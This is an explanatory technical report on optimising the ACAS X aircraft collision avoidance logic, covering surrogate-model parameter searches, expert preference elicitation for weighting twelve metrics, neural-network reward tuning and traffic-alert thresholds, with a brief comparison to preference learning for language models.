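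TCAS induced one of the seven NMACs that occurred with it. The two aircraft would have crossed with 118 ft of vertical separation, but TCAS issued climb advisories to both. It then reversed one aircraft's advisory once and the other's twice within ten seconds, and the late responses led to the NMAC. In the same encounter, ACAS Xo advised one aircraft to descend and the other not to descend, and it issued no reversals.

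Nuisance alerts make up about 83% of the chosen setting's score, although their weight is only 5%, because the risk ratio is so small. The search therefore mostly selected for fewer nuisance alerts among settings that were nearly equally safe. Another setting had one fewer NMAC, but its nuisance rate was 15.3%, which meant about 2,400 more nuisance alerts. One NMAC counts as much as 1,310 nuisance alerts, so this setting's score was worse, at 0.0083.

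Several different settings did almost as well as the chosen one. Seven of the 80 added settings scored between 0.0078 and 0.0081, with alert costs from 0.0038 to 0.0050 and vertical conflict definitions from 4 ft to 90 ft. A single NMAC changes the score by more than twice the gap between the best and worst of these seven, so random variation in the simulations could easily change their order. Smith repeated the search with other outer weights, and nearly the same setting came up in five of the six searches. Its nuisance rate was 16.0% each time, but the number of NMACs ranged from two to six. The search found a good region of settings but did not show that the 103rd setting was the best in it.

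### A vertical conflict definition of zero

All seven added settings with a vertical conflict definition of 0 ft failed badly. Their risk ratios were between 0.29 and 0.54, so up to about half of the NMACs still occurred. Two of the three settings with a definition of 1 ft also failed. All nine failed settings scored at least 30 times as high as the chosen one.

With an NMAC definition of zero, passing 10 ft above another aircraft is not a conflict in the model. Almost nothing incurs the NMAC cost, so it rarely outweighs the cost of an alert. The logic is still optimal for its own cost function, and the failure appeared only because the outer score counted NMACs by the real definition. If the simulation had used the logic's definition, these settings would have looked safe, with nuisance rates of only 6% to 12%.

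Above a few feet, the exact altitude difference used to define a conflict hardly mattered. Four practically identical settings that differed in this definition (28, 39, 66 and 91 ft) each had one NMAC and a nuisance rate of 21.4%. The logic table stores altitude differences only at certain points, so the same points probably count as conflicts under all four definitions. With a definition of zero, there may be no such points.

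Kriging handles a sudden jump like this poorly because it predicts similar scores for nearby settings. One of the best-scoring settings had a definition of 5 ft, and the program kept testing settings near the jump. More than a tenth of its added tests were failures, the last of them on the 117th setting. The 5 ft setting tied with the chosen setting at 0.0078 and was rejected because its nuisance rate was 0.1 percentage points higher. The chosen setting's definition of 90 ft is further from the failures, but the score does not account for that safety margin.

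### Restoring one en-route setting at a time

Smith reset the parameters to their en-route values one at a time and simulated the tuning encounters again to see what each change had contributed.

| En-route value restored | NMACs | Nuisance alert rate | Encounters with a strengthening | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12.9% | 596 | 236 |
| Alert cost | 2 | 20.5% | 279 | 296 |
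| Alerting time | 10 | 10.7% | 171 | 161 |
| Horizontal conflict definition | 0 | 51.6% | 196 | 797 |
| Vertical conflict definition | 2 | 24.1% | 524 | 487 |
| Slow-closure range | 0 | 70.9% | 6,665 | 844 |

The slow-closure range had the largest effect on nuisance alerts. The lower value, 2,000 ft, should activate the slow-closure calculation later than 3,000 ft would, because converging aircraft reach 3,000 ft of separation first, although Smith writes that the lower value activates it earlier. A later start also fits the results better, because it excludes most pairs flying normally on runways 3,000 ft apart.

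The en-route values for this range and for the horizontal conflict definition prevented every NMAC, including the two that remained with the chosen settings, but either value alone would have made ACAS Xo worse than TCAS by the outer score. The shorter en-route alerting time gave the fewest nuisance alerts but five times as many NMACs, because the logic stopped issuing advisories while they could still help.

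Restoring the vertical definition to its en-route value nearly doubled the nuisance rate. This is odd, because the change was only about 10 ft and several settings in the search with a definition of 100 ft showed no such effect. Smith gives no explanation, but the en-route value may be just large enough to include another row of points in the table.

With the lower en-route alert cost, fewer than half as many encounters included a strengthening, probably because the logic alerts earlier when the cost is lower. The outer score does not count strengthenings, so this reduction did not influence the search.

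### Encounters outside the tuning set

A search that tests 120 settings on the same encounters may find one that suits those encounters and few others. Smith therefore tested the chosen settings on two more sets of encounters, both from a statistical model of final approaches. One set contained frequent blunders, while the other had only the sideways deviations of aircraft trying to follow the correct path.

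| | ACAS Xo | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Set with blunders (877 NMACs without a system)** | | |
| NMACs | 1 | 2 |
| Nuisance alert rate | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| Encounters with a strengthening | 158 | 111 |
| Encounters with a reversal | 27 | 224 |
| **Set without blunders (156 NMACs without a system)** | | |
| NMACs | 3 | 17 |
| Nuisance alert rate | 4.2% | 18.1% |
| Encounters with a strengthening | 107 | 376 |
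| Encounters with a reversal | 38 | 925 |

ACAS Xo kept its advantage over TCAS in nuisance alerts and reversals. But its risk ratio in the set without blunders was 0.0192, nearly 14 times the value in the tuning set, although this involved only three NMACs and TCAS did much worse.

A further test covered approaches that never came close to an NMAC. It varied how far one aircraft was behind the other, how fast it was catching up, and how accurately both followed their paths. TCAS alerted in up to about 35% of cases and ACAS Xo in up to about 6%.

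All these tests used runways 3,000 ft apart, and the settings closely fit that distance. When two aircraft are at the same altitude, ACAS Xo alerts if they are within about 2,125 ft of each other, compared with 1,375 ft for TCAS. The larger distance gives more warning of a blunder and is still less than the runway spacing. On runways 1,000 ft apart, however, two aircraft flying normally side by side would be close enough to trigger an alert. ACAS Xo avoids some of these alerts because its altitude limits are much stricter. In Smith's example with that spacing, it alerted only when the other aircraft was less than 200 ft below or 300 ft above, whereas TCAS could alert at a difference of 600 ft.

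In the same example, TCAS started with a preventive advisory, while ACAS Xo usually started with a climb or descent and quickly strengthened it. The hand-tuning team had worked for the opposite of ACAS Xo's behavior in ordinary traffic. A strong first advisory makes sense when only a few seconds remain, but the outer score penalized a "Do not climb" and a descent at 2,500 ft/min equally, so it could not show whether the logic used strong advisories more often than necessary.

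The chosen settings also failed in some of the worst cases that Smith had calculated. ACAS Xo alerted three seconds after a sudden course change of 45°, one second before the limit, and the aircraft avoided an NMAC. When the intruder turned steadily at 3° per second, the alert came after ten seconds, one second too late, and the aircraft passed only 63 ft apart vertically. A steady turn is harder to detect because the aircraft barely converge at first.

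### Changing the outer weights

Smith also used trial and error to choose the weights of 95% and 5%. He ran the whole search with six pairs of weights, compared the best setting from each, and checked his preference against his own ranking of the settings.

| Weights (risk ratio / nuisance rate) | Nuisance alerts equal to one NMAC | NMACs at best setting | Nuisance alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% / 2.5% | 2,690 | 1 | 17.0% |
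| 95% / 5% | 1,310 | 2 | 12.9% |
| 92.5% / 7.5% | 850 | 3 | 13.1% |
| 90% / 10% | 620 | 3 | 12.8% |
| 85% / 15% | 390 | 4 | 11.6% |
| 80% / 20% | 280 | 8 | 10.3% |

He rejected the first pair because preventing one more NMAC required too many extra nuisance alerts, and the pairs below 95% because they allowed more NMACs for little gain. The overall pattern is as expected, but some of these choices depend on a difference of a single NMAC, which is smaller than the variation between searches for nearly the same setting.

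The table also shows that 80 added settings were not always enough. The best setting found for 92.5% and 7.5% is worse on both metrics than the one for 95% and 5%, which was the 103rd setting of the main search. If the search for 92.5% and 7.5% had tried that setting, and the simulation had given the same results, that setting would have scored better. The same is true of the search with 90% and 10%. For the first pair, the published scores do not match the formula at all, with values such as 18.3 where the formula gives 0.006. However, the setting that Smith names as the best does have the lowest score by the formula.

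People therefore no longer had to choose the five numbers that the program set, but they still had to choose the outer weights. Smith suggested learning these weights from experts' preferences, and Lepird's *Multi-objective optimization of next-generation aircraft collision avoidance software* (2015) later developed this approach.

### Later searches over costs and rewards

EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, issued the first specification for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functions in October 2018. According to ICAO, ACAS Xo also prevents unwanted alerts when pilots are keeping visual separation.

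Katz and colleagues still describe surrogate models as an efficient way to tune such systems, but they add that the search must aim for a balance between safety and disruption that regulators, manufacturers and pilots accept.

In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) applied a similar search to logic for unmanned aircraft. Their logic uses no table. It is a neural network trained on simulated encounters to choose the actions that lead to the highest reward, and it can combine a climb or descent with a turn. They fixed the NMAC reward at −1 and searched between −1 and 0 for the rewards for an alert, a reversal and the end of an alert. The penalty for ending an alert discourages the split advisories that von Essen and Giannakopoulou found in the 2011 logic.

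The outer score compared three rates with those of the table-based ACAS Xu. For each metric, Cone and colleagues calculated

*S = ½(M/M₀)² − ½,*

where M is the rate for the new logic and M₀ the rate for ACAS Xu. A metric that matches ACAS Xu scores zero. Because of the square, a large shortfall costs far more than a large improvement can earn. The total was

*V = 0.05 S(NMAC) + 0.80 S(alert) + 0.15 S(reversal).*

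They gave alerts a weight of 80% because many of the trained networks avoided NMACs by alerting in nearly every encounter, and they adjusted the weights as they saw which networks scored best. A metric's effect on the search depends on its scale as well as its weight. NMACs had a small weight, but the best setting had six times the NMAC rate of ACAS Xu, and after squaring, NMACs made up about 62% of its total score. In Smith's search, NMACs had a weight of 95% but made up only about 17% of the best score.

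Random variation caused more trouble here than in Smith's search. Dynamic programming gives the same table every time for the same settings, but two neural networks trained with the same rewards can learn to behave differently. Cone and colleagues therefore trained three networks for each setting, which took six hours, and scored the best of the three. With one set of rewards, the three networks alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. Such differences led the search program to explore an area further, so it kept testing unstable settings. The researchers had to override it and choose some of the 147 settings by hand, for example along a line between two that had worked well.

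For the final comparison they restored a look-ahead function that they had switched off to save time:

| | NMAC rate | Alert rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network before the search | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Neural network after the search | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

The search cut NMACs by 61% and reversals by 75%, but increased alerts by about a third. The tuned network was still worse than ACAS Xu on all three metrics. The comparison used the same encounters as the search, half of which would have ended in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system, so there is no evidence of how well the new rewards work on other encounters. Katz and colleagues say that methods of this kind are often brittle and need careful tuning.

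Recent work on related problems still uses simpler methods. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) trains logic for urban aircraft with different weights on separation, noise and energy, then compares the results, much as Smith did with his outer weights. With all the weight on separation, the logic learned slowly because the separation reward applied only when a conflict was possible. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports setting the reward weights by repeated trials. The researchers judged each trial by separate success criteria, including issuing fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft.

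## Choosing weights for twelve performance metrics from expert comparisons

Smith's score combined two metrics, so he had one ratio of weights to choose. He chose it by repeating the whole search with six pairs of weights. A later search at Lincoln Laboratory used twelve metrics, whose weights have eleven independent ratios. Trying three values of each ratio would require about 177,000 searches, and one search ran for weeks. John Lepird, an MIT student working with the laboratory, instead asked experts to compare finished designs and worked out the weights from their answers. He describes this method, called preference elicitation, in chapter 3 of his 2015 thesis, *Multi-objective optimization of next-generation aircraft collision avoidance software*, and in a related paper with Kochenderfer and Michael Owen, his supervisor at the laboratory.

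### Why the search needs weights

A search program can rank designs only if each one has a single score. An NMAC clearly matters more than a nuisance alert, but Lepird points out that it is hard to say how much more. Many ratios look reasonable, and the search may return very different logic for each.

Designers could avoid choosing weights by looking for the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which no metric can improve without another getting worse, and letting people pick from it, but the number of designs needed to cover the frontier grows exponentially with the number of metrics. Simulating one design took 20 to 25 minutes, even on 512 computing nodes, so a genetic algorithm with 100 designs per generation would have needed two to three months to run 50 generations.

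They could also set limits on eleven metrics and optimise the twelfth, or minimise the distance from an ideal set of results. But choosing the limits, or the ideal and the measure of distance, is no easier than choosing weights.

### The utility formula

Lepird gave each metric a target and converted the measured value into a score. If M is the value and T the target, the formula should be

*score = exp(−M²/T²).*

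The utility of a design is the weighted sum of its scores:

*u = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₂ × score₁₂.*

The thesis prints the first formula without the minus sign, so a design would gain utility by causing more NMACs. It also omits the minus sign from its Kriging model formula, which certainly needs one, so both omissions are probably misprints.

With the minus sign, the scores are as follows:

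| Value of the metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 |
| Half the target | 0.78 |
| At the target | 0.37 |
| One and a half times the target | 0.11 |
| Twice the target | 0.02 |
| Three times the target | 0.0001 |

Reducing a metric from its target to half the target adds 0.41 to its score, while reducing it from three times the target to twice adds only 0.02. A metric that misses its target badly therefore has little influence on the search unless its weight is very large. The squared score that Cone and colleagues later used for unmanned aircraft gives such a metric more influence.

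The effect of a weight thus depends on the target as well, and Lepird does not publish the targets.

### From answers to weights

An expert is shown two designs, X and Y, and asked which they prefer, with "no preference" allowed as an answer. Lepird chose this kind of question because it is easy to answer. Some earlier methods ask people to choose between X for certain and a 50% chance of Y. Such questions can show how much better one option is, but they are harder to answer, so the answers are less reliable.

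Experts sometimes contradict themselves, and the model allows for this. It assumes that an expert has a set of average weights, μ, but answers each question with weights drawn at random around that average. The probability that the expert prefers X is then

*P(X preferred) = Φ(μ·d / s), with s = σ √(d₁² + d₂² + …).*

Here d is the list of differences between the scores of X and Y, and μ·d is the resulting difference in utility. Φ is the same normal probability as in Smith's formula for expected improvement, and σ sets how much the expert's weights vary between answers.

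As an invented example, suppose there are two metrics, safety and alerts, and σ is 0.1. Design X scores 0.5 on safety and 0.3 on alerts, and design Y scores 0.4 and 0.5.

| | Weights 0.60 and 0.40 | Weights 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of X | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Utility of Y | 0.440 | 0.425 |
| Probability that the expert prefers X | 19% | 87% |

If both sets of weights seemed equally likely beforehand and the expert prefers X, the probability of the second set rises from 50% to 82%. The program does this calculation for all possible weights, using all the answers together.

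The thesis also mistakenly divides by s² instead of s. With s², doubling every difference between two designs would move the predicted probability of choosing either one closer to 50%, although a larger difference should not make the choice harder. The error recurs in later formulas, so it may also have been in the program. If so, it would have changed how much each answer counted, but not which design the answer favoured.

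The model sets the probability of "no preference" to the probability that the two utilities differ by less than a small amount. This is an approximation, because the probabilities of preferring X and preferring Y already add up to 100%.

The calculation also needs a prior, which states how likely each possible weight is before the experts answer. For ACAS X, Lepird used exponential distributions whose means were the weights the designers had first chosen by intuition. After updating these distributions with the answers, he took each weight's mean rather than its most probable value. An exponential distribution is highest at zero, so if the answers gave no information about a metric, its most probable weight would be zero, while its mean would stay at the designers' original value.

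### Choosing the next question

Some questions narrow down the weights much more than others. Suppose the safety weight could be anything from 0 to 1, the alert weight is the remainder, and the expert never makes mistakes. If X scores 0.1 higher on safety and Y scores 0.3 higher on alerts, the expert will prefer X only if the safety weight is above 0.75. If Y scores only 0.1 higher on alerts, the dividing line is 0.5. The second question is better because either answer rules out half the range.

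Lepird measured the remaining uncertainty by entropy, which is large when many different weights are still plausible. For each possible question, the program calculates

*expected entropy = the sum, over the possible answers, of (probability of the answer × entropy after that answer),*

and it asks the question with the lowest result. Checking 100 possible questions took about ten seconds on a desktop processor.

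A common alternative is to compare the best design so far with the one most likely to beat it, which works well for finding the best item on a fixed list. But ACAS X designers need weights that also apply to designs the search has not yet produced, and comparing two mediocre designs may provide more information about those weights.

### Tests with a simulated expert

Lepird tested the method on an artificial problem with a known answer. The expert was a computer program with the utility function

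*u = 5x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃,*

and the designs were 100 random sets of values between 0 and 1. Comparisons can reveal only the ratios between the weights, so he measured the error as the angle between the inferred weights and the true ones.

Lepird compared his method mainly with UTASTAR, an established method that uses linear programming to find the weights that violate the stated preferences as little as possible. An answer changes UTASTAR's weights only if it contradicts them, so many answers have no effect. UTASTAR cannot choose questions, so Lepird gave it random ones. He also restricted it to fixed weights like those in his method.

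Each method was run 100 times on the same problem, with up to 50 comparisons. When the expert never made a mistake, the Bayesian method with entropy-based questions had the smallest error, followed by the Bayesian method with random questions and then UTASTAR. The Bayesian method did worst when it kept comparing the best design with its most likely rival. The advantage of entropy-based questions over random ones was fairly reliable, since the order reversed in only 1.4% of the resampled results.

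For the fallible expert, Lepird adapted the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for noisy comparisons. If D is the difference in utility between the better and the worse design, then

*P(no preference) = exp(−βD)*

*P(better design preferred, if the expert states a preference) = exp(αD) / (1 + exp(αD)).*

He set α to 1 and β to 0.1, which gives these probabilities:

| Difference in utility | No preference | Better design preferred, if either |
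|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 82% | 88% |
| 4 | 67% | 98% |

UTASTAR now did only slightly better than guessing the weights at random, while the Bayesian method still improved with more answers. Entropy-based questions again gave the best results.

The simulated expert was unusually indecisive. Two random designs in this test differ by a little under 2 on average, so with the published settings the expert would have no preference in more than four out of five random comparisons. Fifty questions would produce about eight clear answers. The test therefore mostly compares how the methods handle "no preference", and UTASTAR might do better with an expert who is more decisive but sometimes wrong. The test also used three weights, while the ACAS X application had twelve.

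### Nearly equal weights for NMACs and alerts

Lepird next tried the method on a small version of the ACAS X problem, with two design parameters and two metrics. The search first tested 50 designs using weights chosen by intuition. An expert then compared some of these designs and chose those with a suitable balance between safety and disruption. The program then calculated new weights.

| Metric | Weight before | Weight after |
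|---|---|---|
| NMAC rate | 0.990 | 0.508 |
| Alert rate | 0.010 | 0.492 |

The new weights apply to scores that depend on how close each metric is to its own target, so similar weights for alerts and NMACs don't mean the expert thought an alert almost as bad as an NMAC. The designs in this test had NMAC rates of roughly 0.00004 to 0.00008 and nuisance alert rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so the targets must have been very different.

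Suppose the targets were 0.00005 NMACs and 0.4 alerts per encounter. For a design exactly at both targets, the number of alerts that count as much as one NMAC is

*(0.508 / 0.00005) / (0.492 / 0.4) ≈ 8,300.*

With the intuitive weights, it is 792,000. Both numbers depend on the invented targets, but their ratio does not. For any given design, the comparisons reduced the weight of an NMAC relative to an alert by a factor of about 96.

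The search then continued in two branches of 50 designs each, one with the old weights and one with the new. Lepird judged that the search with the old weights concentrated too heavily on safety, and that the new weights gave results closer to what the expert wanted. The comparison was fair because both branches started from the same 50 designs. But it was a single trial with one expert, and a search that gives alerts more weight should be expected to reduce alerts.

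### Five designs and twelve metrics

The full application took several months. The search program varied the eight most important penalties in the logic and measured twelve metrics of safety and operational suitability for every design. After several weeks of searching with weights chosen by intuition, Lepird's group took five of the best designs to the FAA, SESAR (the European programme for modernising air traffic management), potential vendors and pilot associations. These organisations said which designs they preferred and added comments. The program turned these preferences into new weights and continued the search.

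The table gives the weights and the average results of the designs tested before and after the change. Lower values are better for every metric.

| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Average value before | Average value after | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | 0.4977 | 0.4657 | −6% |
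| 4 | 0.0350 | 0.0589 | 0.4643 | 0.4274 | −8% |
| 5 | 0.1050 | 0.0771 | 0.1097 | 0.1265 | +15% |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | +3% |
| 7 | 0.0350 | 0.0385 | 0.0097 | 0.0129 | +33% |
| 8 | 0.0350 | 0.0448 | 0.0426 | 0.0295 | −31% |
| 9 | 0.1700 | 0.0371 | 0.1356 | 0.1479 | +9% |
| 10 | 0.0300 | 0.0470 | 0.6461 | 0.6298 | −3% |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1264 | 0.0123 | −90% |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 | −3% |

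The experts commented that metrics 1 and 2 were better than expected, that metrics 3 and 4 should improve even at the expense of 1 and 2, and that metric 12 needed improvement. Nobody entered these comments into the program, but the weights still changed in line with them. This is a useful check on the calculation, but weaker evidence that the weights were right, because the comments and the preferences came from the same people.

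Some of the largest changes were to metrics not mentioned in the comments, as Lepird summarises them. The weight of metric 6 rose nearly sevenfold, and that of metric 9 fell by 78%. The small number of designs may explain this. Five designs form ten pairs, but the differences within all ten can be calculated from just four of them, which is too few to determine twelve weights separately. If the designs that did well on metric 12 also did well on metric 6, the comparisons would not show which metric had pleased the experts, and the program might raise both weights. Where the comparisons did not determine the weights, the result depended on the designers' original intuition.

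The old weights had also determined which five designs the experts saw. An expert who preferred a very different balance could only choose the least bad of the five. Lepird does not report using entropy to select these comparisons, although that method had worked best in his tests.

The results follow the weights only loosely. Metric 12 improved by 3% after its weight had more than quadrupled, and metric 6 got slightly worse. Either metric may have been close to the best value possible with the eight penalties, or so far above its target that changes in it barely affected the score. Metric 11 improved tenfold after its weight had been halved. It may have benefited from changes made to improve other metrics, but no other metric changed by more than about a third. The decimal point in one of its two values may also be off by one place, in which case the improvement was about 3%.

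Lepird warns that the second stage began where the first had ended, so the results should have improved even with the old weights. A rigorous test would also have continued the search with those weights, as in the two-metric trial, but the group did not have the computing time or staff. The averages also cover every design tried during the search, including those in unexplored areas, so they do not show how good the best design was.

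Still, the extra search time does not easily explain why metrics 5 and 9 got worse. The weight of metric 5 had fallen by about a quarter and that of metric 9 by more than three quarters, so the new weights probably redirected the search. The programme's sponsors reviewed the best designs from the second stage and were satisfied with the balance. Lepird does not report what the pilot associations or vendors thought of them.

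His group later used the method several more times. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019) also mentions that the method was used in developing ACAS X to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

### Combining the preferences of different groups

Lepird's group asked each organisation to judge the designs according to its own stake in the project. A regulator, a manufacturer and a pilot association could therefore disagree for good reasons. But the model has only one set of average weights, so it treats such a disagreement as if one expert had given inconsistent answers.

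Organisations that gave more preferences also had more influence on the weights. If vendors answered thirty questions and pilots answered ten, the vendors' answers would have about three times the effect. Lepird writes that dozens of experts took part, but he doesn't report how many answers each organisation gave or how the experts disagreed. The new weights may be a compromise that most of the experts would have accepted, or they may mainly reflect the views of the group that answered the most questions.

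In some cases no weights can represent the combined answers. Suppose three groups rank three designs in these orders:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | X | Y | Z |
| Group B | Y | Z | X |
| Group C | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers would give all three designs the same score, even though every group has a clear favourite.

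In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when no scores fit the preferences exactly, this model finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to pairs compared more often. In the example, asking about X and Y more often than the other pairs would put X ahead of Y. The person who chooses the questions can therefore affect the outcome without answering any.

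Separate weights for each organisation would have shown where the organisations disagreed, and the FAA and its partners could have negotiated over those differences. But with only five designs, the separate weights would have been even less certain than the combined ones.

Outsiders cannot judge the compromise either, because Lepird withheld the names of the twelve metrics. He wanted to demonstrate the method without putting the priorities of the sponsor, the FAA's TCAS programme office, "on public trial". Metrics 1 and 2 have such low values that they are probably NMAC rates or similar measures of safety. Their combined weight fell from 0.30 to about 0.15. If they do measure safety, passengers and other pilots might want to question that decision, although the average values of both metrics hardly changed, so there is no sign that safety suffered.

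Lepird (2022) offers the method as open-source software in *R Package for Pairwise Preference Elicitation* and describes weights from pairwise comparisons as more transparent than those from other techniques. The ACAS X weights were transparent in this sense to the people who had the metric names and the experts' answers.

### Pairwise comparisons in language models

Developers of language models use pairwise comparisons for a similar purpose, because it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to define a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a Bradley–Terry model converts their choices into a reward for each answer, and the developers train the language model to earn a high reward.

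In the simplest version, a language model's learned reward is a weighted sum of features, just as Lepird's utility is a weighted sum of scores. Lepird had twelve features that the designers had defined and could measure. A language model may have 4,096 or more unnamed features learned from text, so a developer cannot tell from the weights what the people making the comparisons valued. Training can also exploit errors in the learned reward, so developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The ACAS X team could check every new design directly against the twelve metrics.

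Disagreement poses the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues explain that the standard model assumes everyone shares one set of preferences, and that ignoring real differences can distort the reward. Some newer models estimate how reliable each person is, and others learn a separate reward for each person or group. Developers still have to decide whether to aim for the average preference, the preferences of a particular group, or something acceptable to all.

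The choice of which pairs to compare also matters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tested several ways of selecting pairs with the same number of comparisons. When the original model strongly favoured a few answers and the differences in quality were small, concentrating comparisons on those answers worked poorly. Choosing pairs for the information they would provide produced a much better model.

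## Traffic alerts that worsened when the advisory costs changed

The same thesis, *Multi-objective optimization of next-generation aircraft collision avoidance software*, also reports that by 2015, changes made to improve the resolution advisories (RAs) had left ACAS X with worse traffic alerts (TAs) than TCAS. The ACAS X cost function has no cost for a TA. The system derives its TAs from the expected costs of the RAs, so a change that improves the RAs can make the TAs worse.

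### Deriving TAs from the RA costs

TCAS issues TAs by much the same rules as RAs, but with larger thresholds, so they come earlier. According to *Traffic, traffic* (2012), an issue of EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin, a TA nominally comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and 10 to 13 seconds before any RA. On average, one TA in ten leads to an RA, and some RAs come without a TA.

ACAS X has no such thresholds to enlarge, because it issues an RA whenever an RA has the lowest expected cost. Puntin and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Traffic alert optimization for airborne collision avoidance systems*, considered a separate decision model for TAs, which would have to predict how pilots react to a TA. Pilots often manoeuvre after a TA, although they are not supposed to, and often respond faster to an RA that follows one. The model would also need more states and therefore a larger table,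 which Lepird thought might not fit on the available aircraft hardware.

Puntin and Kochenderfer instead wrote a short rule that uses the costs the system has already looked up for the RAs. It needs no further optimisation or storage and very little computing in flight. The system turns a TA on if both of these conditions hold:

- The expected cost of giving no advisory is above an "on" threshold.
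- The cheapest advisory costs only a little more than giving none. The largest difference allowed is the "differential" threshold.

The logic turns a traffic advisory off when the cost of giving no advisory falls below an "off" threshold, if the traffic advisory has lasted at least six seconds and at least six seconds have passed since the last resolution advisory. Lepird's printed rule mixes costs with rewards, which have the opposite sign, but his explanation makes the intended rule clear.

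The cost of giving no advisory serves as a measure of danger. Used alone, it produced many nuisance TAs, because it could pass the "on" threshold while every advisory had a far higher cost and an RA was unlikely. The differential threshold suppressed these TAs by also requiring a small difference between the cost of giving no advisory and that of the lowest-cost advisory. ACAS X issues an RA once an advisory has a lower cost than giving none, so a small difference usually means that an RA is close.

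### Why changes to the RAs affected the TAs

Puntin and Kochenderfer's method appeared to work well, but after they published it, the developers changed the RA logic to make it safer in some encounters with high vertical rates and to reduce alerts before some planned level-offs. Lepird reports that these changes altered the costs in many situations, which in turn changed the TAs.

The TA rule is more sensitive to the costs than the RA logic. Halving every cost would change the TAs but not the RAs, because the TA rule compares the costs with fixed thresholds. Halving the three thresholds as well would restore the old TAs.

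The actual changes were not uniform. For example, an extra penalty on alerts before level-offs would widen the cost difference between issuing an advisory and issuing none in some encounters but not in others. Dynamic programming would then carry this effect back to earlier moments, when a TA is due. Rescaling the thresholds by a single factor cannot undo such changes, and tests that count only RAs would not reveal them.

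### Testing thresholds on stored costs

The developers judged the TAs by four metrics:

- the number of TAs
- the number of surprise RAs, which are RAs without a TA at least six seconds before
- the number of interrupted TAs, which stop and then start again in the same encounter
- the average duration of a TA

Interrupted TAs, and TAs that continue long after the danger has passed, may make pilots trust the system less.

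Puntin and Kochenderfer had tried every combination of thresholds on a grid. This took more than a week on a computing cluster and could have missed good settings between the grid points.

Lepird found it much faster to simulate the encounters once, store the costs, and then apply different TA rules to the stored numbers. This worked because his simulated pilots ignored TAs and responded only to RAs, so changing the TA thresholds did not change the flight paths, the RAs or their costs. For each second of an encounter, he needed only the time, the cost of giving no advisory, the difference between that cost and the cost of the next-best action, and whether an RA was in force.

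This cut the time per encounter from 0.25 seconds to about 0.00002 seconds, a factor of about 15,000. A test on 100,000 encounters took 1.67 seconds on one computer, compared with about three minutes on a 64-node cluster. Lepird puts the storage for a million encounters at 13.4 GB, but his own figures work out to 13.4 gigabits, which is less than 2 GB.

The method assumes that pilots ignore TAs, although Puntin and Kochenderfer had said that pilots often do not. FAA flight safety experts confirmed that the four metrics depend little on how pilots respond to TAs. But the simulation could not measure the main benefit of a TA, which is a faster response to the RA that follows.

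Only the "on" and differential thresholds determine the numbers of TAs and surprise RAs. Lepird could therefore simplify the search by finding values for those two first, then adjusting the "off" threshold to control interruptions and duration.

### The best available trade-offs

Because there were only two thresholds and two metrics, Lepird could look directly for the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs, without needing a weighted score.

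He used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of settings and produces new ones from the best. It ranks them by dominance, where one setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. To use invented figures, a setting with 1,500 TAs and 25 surprise RAs dominates one with 1,600 TAs and 30 surprise RAs. Neither dominates a setting with 2,400 TAs and 13 surprise RAs, because that one has fewer surprise RAs than both.

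The algorithm gives the top rank to all settings that no other setting dominates. It sets these aside, finds the undominated settings among the rest, and repeats this until it has enough parents for the next generation. If the last group is too large, it keeps the settings whose removal would leave the widest gaps in the front, which spreads the population along the whole front.

Lepird ran it for 50 generations with a parent population of 100, on 100,000 simulations based on real traffic. This took about 40 minutes. The resulting front was clearly worse than TCAS:

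- With as many TAs as TCAS, ACAS X would have had about three times as many surprise RAs.
- With as many surprise RAs as TCAS, it would have issued about twice as many TAs.

Because a genetic algorithm can miss good settings, Lepird's group also ran a brute-force search for a week, which gave similar results. No threshold setting could match TCAS on both metrics, so the problem had to be in the rule or the costs it used.

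A search with a weighted score would have made this harder to see, because it would have returned only one disappointing setting, and the developers might have blamed the weights.

### A gap straight ahead

To find the cause, Lepird plotted the alerts for two level aircraft flying directly at each other at 250 knots, for every combination of relative altitude and time to closest approach. The plot showed two faults.

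The more serious problem was a large gap in the TA region around equal altitude, about 25 seconds before closest approach. The RA logic has a similar gap, the notch that Kochenderfer and colleagues pointed out in 2012, where it delays an advisory until it is clearer which aircraft will be higher.

Waiting has no benefit for a TA, because a TA does not specify a direction. The system will almost certainly issue an RA within seconds, and only the choice of RA is uncertain. In the gap, giving no advisory already has a high cost, but every advisory has a higher one because it might be the wrong one. The difference is therefore too large to meet the second condition, and the system does not issue a TA. Under the rule, a large difference counts as a sign that an RA is unlikely, but here it only means that the direction is uncertain. As a result, pilots could fail to get a timely TA when an intruder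 was straight ahead at their own altitude.

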